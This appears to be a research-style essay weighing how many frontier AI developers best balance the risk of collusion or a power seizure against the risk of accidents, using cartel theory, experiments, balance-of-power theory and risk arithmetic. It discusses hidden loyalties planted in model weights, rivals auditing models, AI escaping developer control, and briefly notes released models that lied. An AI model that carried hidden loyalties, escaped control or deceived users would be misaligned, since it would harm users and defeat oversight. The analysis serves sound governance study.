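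A price cartel can survive with a company outside it, but a pact to hide an abuse can't, because the outsider can publish the evidence. The last column is therefore the better guide to a pact of silence, and its figure falls from 100% with four companies to 4% with five.

The same reasoning applies to bribes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company head can divide $100 billion among his rivals, and that each would gain $22 billion in new business by exposing him. He can buy the silence of four rivals for $88 billion, but five would cost $110 billion, which is more than he has to offer. A president doesn't face this limit, because he can threaten companies instead of paying them, and threatening ten is little harder than threatening four.

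The exact line at five depends on assumptions that AI developers don't meet. They aren't identical, and Selten expected the line to move if costs or demand were different. The companies in his model also can't break an agreement once they have signed it. No court would enforce a contract to conceal a crime, so the members of a real pact would have to want to keep it.

Economists have a standard formula for agreements that nobody can enforce. Suppose n companies share a profit of 1 in every round. One that undercuts the rest can take the whole profit once, but the agreement then collapses and it earns nothing afterwards. Let d be what a dollar in the next round is worth today, as a fraction of a dollar. Keeping the agreement is worth (1/n) × (1 + d + d² + …), or 1 ÷ (n(1 − d)). This is at least as good as cheating if

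d ≥ (n − 1) ÷ n

Two companies can keep an agreement if d is at least 0.5, four need 0.75, and five need 0.8. But an AI developer might think that cheating now would put it ahead for good. It would then have no later rounds to lose, so even an agreement between two developers could fail. This makes agreements to hold back development fragile, but not agreements to stay silent, because staying silent doesn't set a developer back in the race.

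### What happens when people play the companies

Experimenters have tested these ideas by paying people, usually students, to run imaginary companies. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, put the limit on the number of companies that can collude tacitly below Selten's limit for binding agreements (summarised in Davies and Olczak, 2008, *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*). They combined 19 earlier studies in which players couldn't talk, and found that on average only pairs held back their output. In their own experiments, pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three came close to ordinary competition, and groups of four or more never colluded.

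Later work mostly supports this. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) found less tacit collusion with three companies than with two, and less again with four. Since short experiments might not give people time to learn to cooperate, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran theirs for 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly became collusive, but no group of four became permanently collusive.

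Talking changes the result a great deal. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, had 168 students set prices between 0 and 100 in markets of two, four, six or eight companies. The company with the lowest price won all the customers, so competition pushed prices towards zero. In one phase, players could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. The table shows the average selling price.

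| Companies | Without talking | With talking | Gain from talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Eight companies that could talk kept prices slightly higher than two that couldn't. Talking helped groups of four most, since pairs already did fairly well without it. The effect also lasted after the talking stopped. Groups of four that could talk only in the first phase had an average price of 67 in the second, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Fonseca and Normann ran only six markets of each size and caution against generalizing from the exact numbers, but all 24 markets that gained the chance to talk raised their prices.

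Later experiments further weaken the case for any fixed threshold. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, again found that pairs colluded more easily than larger groups when companies could not communicate, but the number of companies made no significant difference when they could. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* held the incentive to collude constant and found that the number of companies had no direct effect. If this is right, larger groups collude less only because each member's share of the gains is smaller. Five AI developers with a great deal to gain from a pact might then keep it as well as two would.

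Real cartels are larger than one would expect from experiments in which companies can't communicate. Davies and Olczak looked at 41 cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1990 and 2006, and the median cartel had five members. This shows that five competitors can organise a cartel, but not that five is the easiest number, because investigators catch only some cartels and two companies may be able to collude without one. Many of these cartels also had members of very different sizes, although in experiments unequal companies collude less easily when they can't communicate.

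Whether the leaders of AI developers talk privately may therefore matter more than whether there are three developers or six. Public statements seem less dangerous. In the experiments described in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, non-binding public announcements helped companies keep prices high only when there were two companies of equal size.

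### Agreeing to slow down

The leaders of the largest American developers began to coordinate in public in September 2026, for a reason many people would approve of. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down together so that safety research could catch up, and leaders at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the idea the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly breaks antitrust law and makes subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to any company slowing down by itself. Their evidence includes the July statement by employees of several laboratories about the competitive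 pressure not to slow down alone. Public replies to an essay may be weak evidence of an agreement, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies did more than share an opinion.

Lawyers disagree about the risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns companies that courts could treat such a deal as a restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. An existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection, so the firm recommends involving the government and perhaps seeking a new exemption from Congress. Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the talks "or at least" enabled them.

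Official guidance is also missing. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, appeared in mid-2026. The article points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over whether a competitor's model passes it.

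A good motive is a weak defence in competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, compared AI companies to a cartel. It also mentions a European precedent involving car emissions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. AI companies would be agreeing to take more care instead of less, but the car case also involved a member exposing a pact when the law rewarded it for doing so.

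An agreement on pace could strengthen rivalry in one respect, by bringing more developers close enough to the leaders to act as checks. Suppose the four defendants worked at half speed for a year while an outsider seven months behind them kept its usual pace. They would make six months of progress and the outsider twelve, so the gap would shrink to one month. Like Selten's outsider, this one would gain from an agreement it hadn't joined, which is why members may refuse to start. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

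The contact the agreement requires could weaken rivalry. Leaders who meet every month to discuss pace will also learn how the others react to pressure, what they want, and which subjects to avoid. They may come to see public criticism of one another as a threat to the talks. If Fonseca and Normann's groups of four are any guide, these habits could last after the talks end.

A government mediator could keep companies from straying into other subjects, but this would give the president a place in talks among all the companies that might have to resist him. An independent observer required to publish minutes would be better, as would an agreement giving each side the right to inspect the other. In 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recall, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, and they remained rivals. Embedded evaluators, which OpenAI and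 Anthropic have each promised, carry less risk because they add people who can expose an abuse and don't require the companies to agree on how fast to work.

### Two great powers or many

Cartel research suggests that two is the worst number above one. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who compared states with firms in a market, argued in 1964, and at greater length in 1979, that international politics is more stable with two leading powers (a bipolar system) than with three or more (a multipolar system). When there are two, each knows where the threat comes from, and neither can leave the other's resistance to someone else. They match each other mainly by their own efforts, so neither depends on allies who might change sides.

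Two AI developers would have some of these advantages. Each would study the other's models closely, and neither could wait for a third company to speak up. But Waltz asked whether the two powers would survive and avoid a major war, not whether they would protect anyone else. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States protested but did not intervene. Two developers, or two governments with AI, could be stable in the same way if neither interfered with what the other did at home.

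Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer made the opposite case in 1964. Their definition of stability included the condition that no single nation becomes dominant, which is closer to what matters here. They started from the number of pairs among n powers:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Two powers form one pair, three form three, four form six and five form ten. With more pairs, two powers that quarrel over one matter are more likely to need each other in another. Each power also has to divide its attention among all the others. A power with four rivals can give each only a quarter of the attention it could give a single rival, if it divides its attention equally, so it is harder for any quarrel to build up into a war. Deutsch and Singer accepted that a multipolar system might also destroy itself in the long run, but thought a tight bipolar system was less stable.

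Divided attention may prevent wars, but it weakens auditing. Suppose each developer has 12 engineers who test rivals' models, and finding a hidden loyalty takes a team of at least six. With three developers, each can assign six engineers to each of its two rivals, so two capable teams examine every model. With five, each has only three engineers per rival. Twelve engineers still examine every model, but in four teams that are each too small to find a hidden loyalty. The developers would need to pool their engineers or divide up the models, with each auditing only one or two rivals.

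Morton Kaplan thought in 1957 that a balance-of-power system needs at least five major powers, and preferably more. The powers must also oppose any power that threatens to dominate, stop fighting before they eliminate a major power, and let a defeated one return as a possible partner. If a system of three loses one, the remaining two face each other with nobody to tip the balance, whereas a system of five can lose one or two and still have a choice of partners. Kaplan chose five as a judgement about the margin for error and did not derive it from a formal model.

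Later researchers built formal models. R. Harrison Wagner (1986) used game theory to study powers that want to gain resources and survive. He found that systems of two to five powers can be stable, and that three is the most stable number. In the models of Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook, a power is essential if it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. The others have no reason to preserve a power that can't do this, so it will probably not survive.

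### Coalition arithmetic

Whether a developer is essential depends on its share of whatever decides the contest. In a fight over a country's networks, the deciding resource might be computing power. In the examples that follow, the side with more computing power wins.

If three developers have shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, any two outweigh the third. The leader can't dominate if the other two stand together, because they have 55%. All three are essential, since each can turn a losing side into a winning one by joining it.

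Niou and Ordeshook also explain how the weakest might survive an attack. If the developers with 45% and 30% joined forces against the one with 25%, the weakest could offer the leader 5 points of its share, bringing the leader to exactly half. The leader would gain without a fight. The developer with 30% would then have good reason to drop the attack, because if it helped the leader take any more, the leader would outweigh the other two combined and could turn on it next. This works only if developers can transfer part of their share. AI companies can transfer computing power, as SpaceX did when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, though it did so for rent, not to escape an attack.

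With shares of 55, 25 and 20%, the leader outweighs its rivals combined, so no coalition can stop it. This industry has as many developers as the first one, but rivalry checks the leader no more than it would if there were only one developer. Splitting the other 45% among more developers would not change that.

With shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10%, the fourth developer makes no difference if everyone takes a side, because two of the large developers will always be on the same side and win with at least 60%. The effective number of developers based on size is 3.6, but only three can affect which coalition wins. The fourth matters only if a large developer stays neutral, when it can decide a fight between the other two by 40% to 30%.

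Neutrality is probably common, so the calculation should include it. Suppose the controller heads one of several equally powerful developers. Each rival independently has a 30% chance of resisting him and otherwise stays neutral. A single rival can only match the controller, so at least two must resist to outweigh him.

| Equal developers, including the controller's | Rivals | Chance that at least two resist |
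|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 4 | 35% |

A large leader can cancel the benefit of having more developers. If the controller has 40% and three rivals have 20% each, two rivals together only match the controller, so all three must resist. The chance of that is 2.7%, which makes these four developers a weaker check than three equal ones.

These sums apply to helping others resist and, if the contest is over capacity, to keeping them supplied. They have little bearing on exposure, where size hardly matters.

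### When balancing fails

All of these arguments assume that powers under threat will resist. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) described two ways resistance goes wrong when there are several great powers. If leaders think defence is easy, they leave the fighting to others, hoping to preserve their own strength, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did when Germany grew stronger in the 1930s. If they think attack has the advantage, they follow their allies into war at once because their own security depends on them, as in 1914.

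A developer makes the first mistake, a form of the volunteer's dilemma, when it leaves the risk of speaking out to another company. Developers would tend to do this when the controller's plan looked slow or unlikely to succeed, which is also when he would be easiest to stop. The second mistake is more likely in a race. A developer tied to a partner or a government might follow that ally into a reckless contest because it believes that whoever moves first will win.

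William Wohlforth and colleagues (2007) tested the broader theory against eight historical cases outside modern Europe, spanning about two thousand years. They found that one power often came to dominate its system, and that balancing did little to explain the cases in which none did. In ancient China, seven major states competed during the Warring States period, two more than Kaplan's minimum. Qin conquered the other six by 221 BC. Its enemies formed several alliances that kept falling apart, partly because Qin could offer separate deals to their members.

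This evidence counts against any claim that a certain number of rivals is enough by itself. But the new cases didn't include modern Europe, where many historians think balancing worked, so they don't show that numbers are useless. Ancient rulers also had slow and poor information about each other, whereas AI developers can see a competitor's new model on the day of its release, though not the models it keeps in-house.

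### How far companies resemble states

Balance-of-power theory describes states with no authority above them, whereas AI developers are subject to courts, police and legislatures. While those institutions work, rivals don't have to be more powerful than a company head to stop an abuse, because they can take their evidence to a judge. AI developers would be more like great powers if the person in control were a head of government who had taken over the courts, but by then that person could probably also command the country's companies.

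Developers can also merge or sell themselves, so the number can fall from five to four if a founder accepts a good price. States rarely do this by choice. A weaker state can also retreat within its territory and fight on familiar ground, which makes it harder to conquer. A developer has no territory to retreat to, and it might lose its chips or its best staff within months without anyone attacking it.

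Copying, by contrast, keeps more developers in the contest than the cost of training would otherwise allow. A state can take decades to build the industry behind a modern army, but a developer may approach a rival's ability in months by distilling its model or repeating its published methods. If AI takes over AI research, however, a leader could pull away faster than its rivals could form a coalition, and the shares in the coalition examples would be out of date before anyone agreed to act on them.

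The analogy with great powers therefore fits governments better than companies. On the June 2026 scores, only two governments had a frontier developer within a year of the leader, so Waltz's arguments about two powers, and the Hungarian objection to them, apply to Washington and Beijing. The research on cartels is a better guide to the companies, because it concerns organisations that want profit, are subject to the law and can make deals. Its weakness is that the students in its experiments played for about £14 each and risked far less than an executive does by crossing a rival or a president.

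### From two developers to five

The table compares the main results, counting the controller's own company as one of the developers and assuming that all are about equal in size.

| Developers | Binding pact (Selten) | Collusion in silence (experiments) | Outweighing the controller | View in the stability debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Certain | Sometimes | Impossible, since the one rival only matches him | Best for Waltz |
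| 3 | Certain | Rare | Both rivals must resist | Most stable for Wagner |
| 4 | Certain | Very rare | Any two of three rivals | Between the favoured numbers |
| 5 | 22%, or 4% with everyone in it | Very rare | Any two of four rivals | Kaplan's minimum |

Adding a third developer brings the largest change. It makes tacit collusion much rarer and lets the two rivals outweigh the controller, but only if both resist. A fourth developer allows one rival to fail or stay neutral, and a fifth allows two. In Selten's model, five is also the smallest number at which a pact is unlikely, which matters if the companies can sign enforceable agreements.

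Waltz and Wagner favour smaller numbers because they asked which powers survive and whether they fight. If the aim is to protect other people from abuse, I give more weight to the cartel research and the coalition arithmetic, which both support having at least four.

This evidence gives no strong reason to want many more than five developers. In Selten's model, the chance of a pact is about 1% with six companies. In the experiments where companies couldn't talk, prices were close to zero with four or more companies. Where they could talk, going from six companies to eight lowered the average price only from 65 to 55. Stopping regular private talks would do far more to prevent collusion than adding companies, since the price for groups of four was 81 with messages and 6 without.

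On the June 2026 scores, a three-month cut-off leaves two developers, the number most open to tacit collusion. A five-month cut-off leaves three, in which case one neutral company can prevent a coalition. An eight-month cut-off leaves seven, but if Washington and Beijing each command their own companies, there are only two independent decision-makers. Rivalry's value as a check then depends on whether either government would act for the other's citizens.

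## Weigh the added accident risk of each extra developer

Four or five developers are harder to draw into a pact than two. But each of them also trains AI that might escape the developer's control and kill large numbers of people, or that thieves might steal. The best number therefore depends on how much accident risk each extra developer adds, as well as how much protection it gives.

### How a race erodes caution

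*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the best-known model of the problem. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

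A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

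s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If s is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Each additional team lowers s, because a team that probably wouldn't have won has less to lose by taking risks with safety.

The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1, and gives the chance of a disaster.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
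| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Accident risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it can't win otherwise. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest drops precautions until the second-strongest no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. With more teams, the second-strongest is usually closer behind, so the strongest drops more precautions.

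More teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five is rarely weak. Reducing enmity lowers the risk more reliably. In the first column of the table, halving it would cut the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

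The result about knowledge is a problem for having rivals audit each other, since auditors learn a great deal about a competitor's capability. But the teams in this model choose their safety level only once, so none can slow down because another has. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that questions about who can observe whom over time don't arise in such a model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies keep adjusting their speed and found the reverse, that a slow pace is harder to sustain if the companies can hide new capabilities until release. Their model is closer to the AI industry, where developers respond to each other's releases within weeks.

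In most newer models, more competitors make a race riskier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it from safety towards speed. Beyond a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway and may as well try to win.

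Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two competing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan assumes the 75%, taking it from a published scenario, so the paper's result is only how the risk changes with the number of laboratories. Gan also assumes that, at any given speed, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many laboratories it has, so the whole increase comes from racing.

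The added accident risk also depends on which developer joins the race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies are more likely to rush out unsafe AI when their technologies are similar, so a developer with a separate model lineage may be safer as well as a better check. In a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged chose unsafe development more often. If companies behave the same way, a generous limit on how far behind a developer can be and still count as a check would include some of the most reckless ones. A cautious newcomer could instead make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a government project designed for safety could encourage private competitors to be more careful, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to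 favor speed over safety*.

### Each project is another chance of disaster

Extra developers would add risk even if none of them raced. If each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 5.9% for three developers and 11.4% for six. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it "global Russian roulette" when several powers take such gambles.

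A reader raised this objection in the online comments on Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note about a single Western project. The reader compared building powerful AI to drawing balls from an urn that contains some misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The reader thought that killing people is easier than protecting them, so a safe AI that arrives three months before a dangerous one doesn't help much. On this view, the world should draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one before drawing again.

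One of the two authors replied that a good developer could also rescue the rest. It might find a reliable way to make AI safe, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, and others would follow. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. The author expected the good developer's influence to outweigh the added accident risk for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

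They disagree mainly about whether other AI could contain a dangerous one. If defence is about as easy as attack, many sound systems can shut down a rogue one, much as societies deal with criminals, and developers can learn from the failure. If a single dominant AI goes wrong, they get no second attempt. But competition might make many AI systems worse over time, if those that spend effort on people's interests are outcompeted by those that only try to grow.

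The formula also overstates the risk if developers make the same mistakes. A sixth developer that uses the same methods as the other five adds less than another 2% risk, though it is also less useful as an auditor.

### More places to steal from

Someone who steals a model's weights gains a capable AI without any of the developer's safeguards. The reader who made the urn comparison also calculated how the number of projects affects the risk of theft. In the example, a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide the effort and might have a 33% chance against each, but the chance of robbing at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the thief's chance against each fell to about 21%. Companies also differ in how much they care about security, and the thief can target the one with the weakest security.

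Davidson and Hadshar reply that a merged project would be a more tempting target. China might take the merger as proof that the United States was trying to dominate AI and attack earlier and harder. The merged project might also be larger than the companies it replaced, with perhaps 1,000 staff instead of 300 spread over three companies, so more people could leak. One of the authors expects that the US government could give very strong security to between two and five projects. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more people would want them, and don't know which effect is larger.

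### The case for keeping several

Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could slow a race between companies in one country, for example by requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model. The urn reader objected that this would amount to centralisation. Davidson and Hadshar use that word only for a single project that does all the initial training, because only that would give one group sole control of the technology.

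In Gan's model, limiting research speed reduces risk much more than requiring safety work. With three laboratories, requiring each to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, cuts the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing faster. A common limit on research speed cuts it to 6%.

Rivals may also compete to be safer, by examining each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible, but the evidence for this is thin. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and that there is little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run. In a later exchange, the urn reader said that several companies had released models that plainly lied, and that customers, including the reader, used them anyway. The author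 agreed that this weakened the argument, and wrote that two projects were still probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

The strongest objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. People with power usually depend on others of similar strength, which gives them a reason to behave decently. The head of the only project would no longer have that reason, and the job would attract people who want power for its own sake. Even a kind ruler could take away everyone else's freedom at any time. Two or three projects avoid much of this danger as long as they don't collude.

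Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note and lists ways it could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be made secure, or perhaps regulation wouldn't restrain the companies. China might not speed up in response to a merger, in which case the United States would have a longer lead and could go more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and say they haven't modelled how that risk trades off against concentrated power. One reader replied that if an AI takeover is likely, the number of projects hardly matters compared with how careful the first successful one is. Another argued that a merger would slow progress, leaving more time for safety work.

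A compromise proposed in the comments would let one project do the initial training and safety tests, while more than five companies adapted its models and sold them. This would reduce the number of dangerous experiments and still give the public several suppliers. But every company's model would start from the same weights, so anyone who planted a hidden loyalty in them would reach every company's customers.

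### Adding the two risks together

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two dangers trade off. Each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. There is a 20% chance that the head of one of them tries to seize power, and he succeeds only if every rival fails to stop him. Each rival fails half the time, and a fifth of those failures have a common cause, as in the beta-factor model. That cause therefore strikes 10% of the time, and the chance that all n − 1 rivals fail is

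0.1 + 0.9 × (0.4 ÷ 0.9)ⁿ⁻¹

With three developers there are two rivals, so this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.198, or about 28%. Multiplying by 20% gives a 5.6% chance of a successful seizure.

| Developers | Accident | Successful seizure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.6% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2.7% | 12.3% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 2.3% | 13.7% |

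The sums come from unrounded figures. They double-count cases in which both disasters happen, which inflates them by less than half a percentage point.

Adding a second developer lowers seizure risk by ten points and raises accident risk by two. Adding a fifth lowers seizure risk by less than one point and raises accident risk by nearly two. The sum of the two risks is nearly the same with three or four developers and only one point higher with five.

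The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Best number | Sum at that number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, barely ahead of 3 | 11.3% |
| Accident risk of 0.5% per developer | 5 | 5.2% |
| Accident risk of 5% per developer | 2, barely ahead of 3 | 19.8% |
| Accident risk per developer rises by 1 point with each extra rival | 2 | 15.9% |
| 5% chance of an attempted seizure | 2 | 6.5% |
| 50% chance of an attempted seizure | 5 | 16.4% |
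| Half of rivals' failures have a common cause | 3 | 12.5% |
| Each rival fails 70% of the time | 4 | 15.3% |

The fourth row adds a mild race, in which one developer alone has a 2% accident risk, two have 3% each and three have 4% each. This lowers the best number of developers from four to two. A single developer is best if the chance of an accident is above about 11% per developer, or if the chance of an attempted seizure of power is below about 4%.

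The sum also weights the two disasters equally. Someone who thinks an accident that kills everyone is twice as bad as a dictatorship should give it twice the weight, and would then prefer three developers.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. No frontier AI has caused a catastrophe of this kind, nobody has tried to seize a country with one, and the failure rates for rivals are guesses. Someone who fears accidents can therefore put their own estimates into the formula and get two developers, while someone who fears dictators can use the same formula and get five.

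Making each developer safer would help more than choosing exactly the right number of developers. Cutting the accident risk per developer from 2% to 0.5% reduces the lowest possible sum by six points, while the choice between three, four and five developers changes it by about one. Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. The choice between one project and several seems to them to matter much less than whether either arrangement is run well.
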